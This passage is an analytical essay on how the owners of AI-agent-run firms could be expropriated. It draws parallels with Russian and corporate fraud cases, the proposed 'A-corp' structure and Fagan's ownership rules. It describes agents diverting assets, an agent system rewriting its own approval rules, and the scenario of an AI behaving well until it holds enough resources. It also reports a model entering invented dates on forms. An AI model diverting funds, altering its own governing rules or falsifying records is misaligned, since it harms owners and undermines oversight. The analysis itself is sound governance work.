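Proof matters less to the sole owner of an AI-run firm than it did to minority shareholders in Russia, who couldn't dismiss the insiders even when everyone knew what they were doing. A sole owner can switch off the agent on suspicion alone and replace it. This is probably the most important difference, because it limits how long the taking can last, though it doesn't recover what has already been taken. It also helps only an owner who controls the agent, so someone with 20 percent of the company couldn't rely on it.

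### Control of records and courts

The worst Russian cases depended on powers such as the votes to pass a dilution, a judge who owed a favour, or the ability to threaten an owner with prison. No AI agent has these powers, so a repeat of Yukos by an agent acting alone is hard to imagine under present law.

An AI agent could have much more control over a firm's internal records than a human manager. At Satyam, the managers needed staff to forge bank statements, and any of those staff could have exposed the fraud. A single agent can place the orders, make the payments and write the accounts. The owners then lose the protection of separate checks, as Russian owners did when a single official controlled both the register and the court.

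An agent may also be able to change the rules it works under. During a website update at one of Skyfall's businesses, two of Steve's agents kept passing the same task back and forth. Stanciuc reports that the system then changed its own rules and now has a coordinating agent that settles such disputes. The repair was sensible, but if a human manager rewrote a company's approval rules, shareholders would want to know and would normally have to agree.

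### Companies designed for AI managers

Lawyers have begun to propose rules for firms run by AI agents. Arbel and colleagues suggest a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. The A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, but the agents would own nothing.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, which its owner would give to a top-level AI manager. The manager could issue limited permissions to other agents, for example to read the firm's emails or to spend up to $100. A public registry would list the human owners and the permissions, so a bank could check a payment within milliseconds and refuse any over the limit. Every action would carry a digital signature that investigators could trace through the agents to the A-corp and its owner.

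The check before money leaves the firm is the best part of this for outside owners. Bulgaria's reform also worked mainly by stopping bad transactions in advance. A limit on each payment would block the sale of a whole factory, but it would do less to stop ordinary purchases at inflated prices. If an agent makes 50 purchases a day at $100 each, and each is worth only $80, the owners lose $365,000 a year even though no payment exceeds the limit.

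The top-level manager is a bigger problem. Arbel and colleagues say that an agent with the main key could spend the A-corp's assets "how it liked". The law would treat any properly signed action as the company's own, so the company couldn't argue that an agent had exceeded its authority. This protects people who do business with the A-corp, but it also means that the owners can't get out of a ruinous contract once it is properly signed, unless the other side was part of a fraud.

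Arbel and colleagues expect the AI agents managing an A-corp to look after its assets because the agents need those assets for their goals. If the A-corp broke the law, a court would take some of its property, and the agents would learn to avoid that. The argument is fairly convincing when the victim is a stranger, but much less so when the owners are the victims. If an agent diverts $300,000 from a firm worth $1 million and a court fines the firm $200,000, the owners bear both losses and are left with $500,000.

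Badly run A-corps would also run out of money and disappear, leaving the ones whose agents work together for shared goals. That may improve A-corps over time, but each failure is still a total loss for somebody. The survivors would be the firms that most effectively serve their managers' goals, which aren't necessarily the owners' goals.

Arbel and colleagues write in a footnote that an owner who finds that the agent has other aims might take out all the assets as dividends and close the company. Or, if the firm is doing well, the owner might pay the agent a salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals.

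The extended diversion model suggests when a salary would be worth paying. If the agent puts no value on the owner's profits (r is 0) and its salary is a fixed share of reported profits, that share works like α.

| c | Salary | Agent diverts | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% of reported profits | 45% | 49.5% |
| 1 | None | 100% | Nothing |
| 1 | 50% of reported profits | 50% | 25% |

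The salary costs the owner slightly more than it saves when diversion is fairly costly. When diversion is cheap, the owner gives up half of the reported profits to save a quarter of the total. The owner would then do better to switch the agent off and use a more trustworthy one, if one is available.

Arbel and colleagues report that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because they would be useful mostly for crime. Another objection is that an AI might behave well for years and then pursue other goals once it controls enough resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that the legal system could watch an A-corp's assets and confiscate them, and that an agent with a lawful way to get what it needs has less reason to break the law. Many insiders in Asia before 1997 likewise had good reason to leave money in their firms during the boom, but investors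 could infer little from this about what those insiders would do in a slump.

### Firms without a known owner

An owner can lose an AI-run business without anyone stealing it. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes payment. If the record of who owns it disappears, the newsletter keeps running and bringing in money that nobody can claim.

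Fagan proposes two rules. As long as someone can trace an AI system to its owner, the owner should also own what it produces. This would presumably include the earnings of any new agents the system creates. If nobody can trace the system to an owner, and it runs on a large cloud provider's servers, it should belong to the first person who gains access to it and takes charge. If doing so costs more than the system is worth, the government or a charity could pay a bounty.

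The first rule helps outside owners because, if an agent moved the firm's business to a second agent, the owners would have a claim on the second agent too. The rule for untraceable systems resembles the Russian law that protected good-faith buyers of stolen buildings. It puts assets back to use quickly, but the former owner loses them. It could also reward an insider who let the records lapse and then came forward as the finder, so a court would need to ask how the link to the owners was lost.

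Fagan's main worry is tax. An owner could hide its link to an AI system and take the profits anonymously, gaining an advantage over competitors that pay tax. If the system belonged to a company with several shareholders, this would hurt them too, because profits hidden from the tax office are usually also hidden from shareholders, as happened at the Russian oil companies.

### When a person tunnels through the agent

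The most familiar danger to outside owners is a human insider who controls the agent. The insider may own a majority of the shares or be the only person who can change the agent's instructions. Doubts about an AI's motives do not apply in this case, because the insider wants the money.

Suppose an AI-run company earns $10 million a year before paying for computing, which would cost $2 million at a fair price. Its majority shareholder owns 51 percent and has its AI agent buy the computing for $6 million from a company he owns outright. The firm's profit falls from $8 million to $4 million. He loses $2.04 million through his shares but gains $4 million through the supplier. The outside owners' share of the profit falls from $3.92 million to $1.96 million. AI companies publish prices for their standard models, so outsiders could spot the overcharge on a standard service, but a customized service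 may have no market price to compare it with.

An agent could make this kind of tunneling easier by replacing human accomplices, who might confess. Adelphia's staff wrote false receipts, and two executives at First Brands have reportedly confessed. A program doesn't feel guilty or bargain with prosecutors. It may refuse a dishonest instruction, as Fable did in the December test when it wouldn't enter a false birth date on a form. But Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented dates on such forms, and an insider can try another model if one refuses.

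An insider could also blame the agent, saying that it chose the supplier by itself, and courts usually give managers the benefit of the doubt on business decisions. Arbel and colleagues expect even users who have done nothing wrong to prefer that their AI agents' actions can't be traced to them, because this lowers their risk of being sued. Their A-corp would have to register its owners, and would not protect an owner who had directly ordered something illegal.

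Whether an agent makes a human insider harder or easier to catch depends largely on who keeps the logs. An accomplice can forget a conversation or lie about it, but a saved instruction to buy from the insider's company at three times the fair price is excellent evidence. If the insider can delete that instruction, the outside owners may be worse off than with a human manager, because they have nobody to question. If an auditor or cloud provider holds a copy the insider can't change, they could be better off than any shareholders described so far. The signatures that Arbel and colleagues propose would record which agent approved a payment, but catching the person behind it would also require a record of what people had told the agent to do.

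Creditors face a similar risk. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, as for ordinary companies, so an owner would normally lose only what he had put in. Even a sole owner could therefore use the agent to loot the company at their expense. Courts can already make owners pay a company's debts if they left it with too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide a fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps, because it's so easy to start another one.
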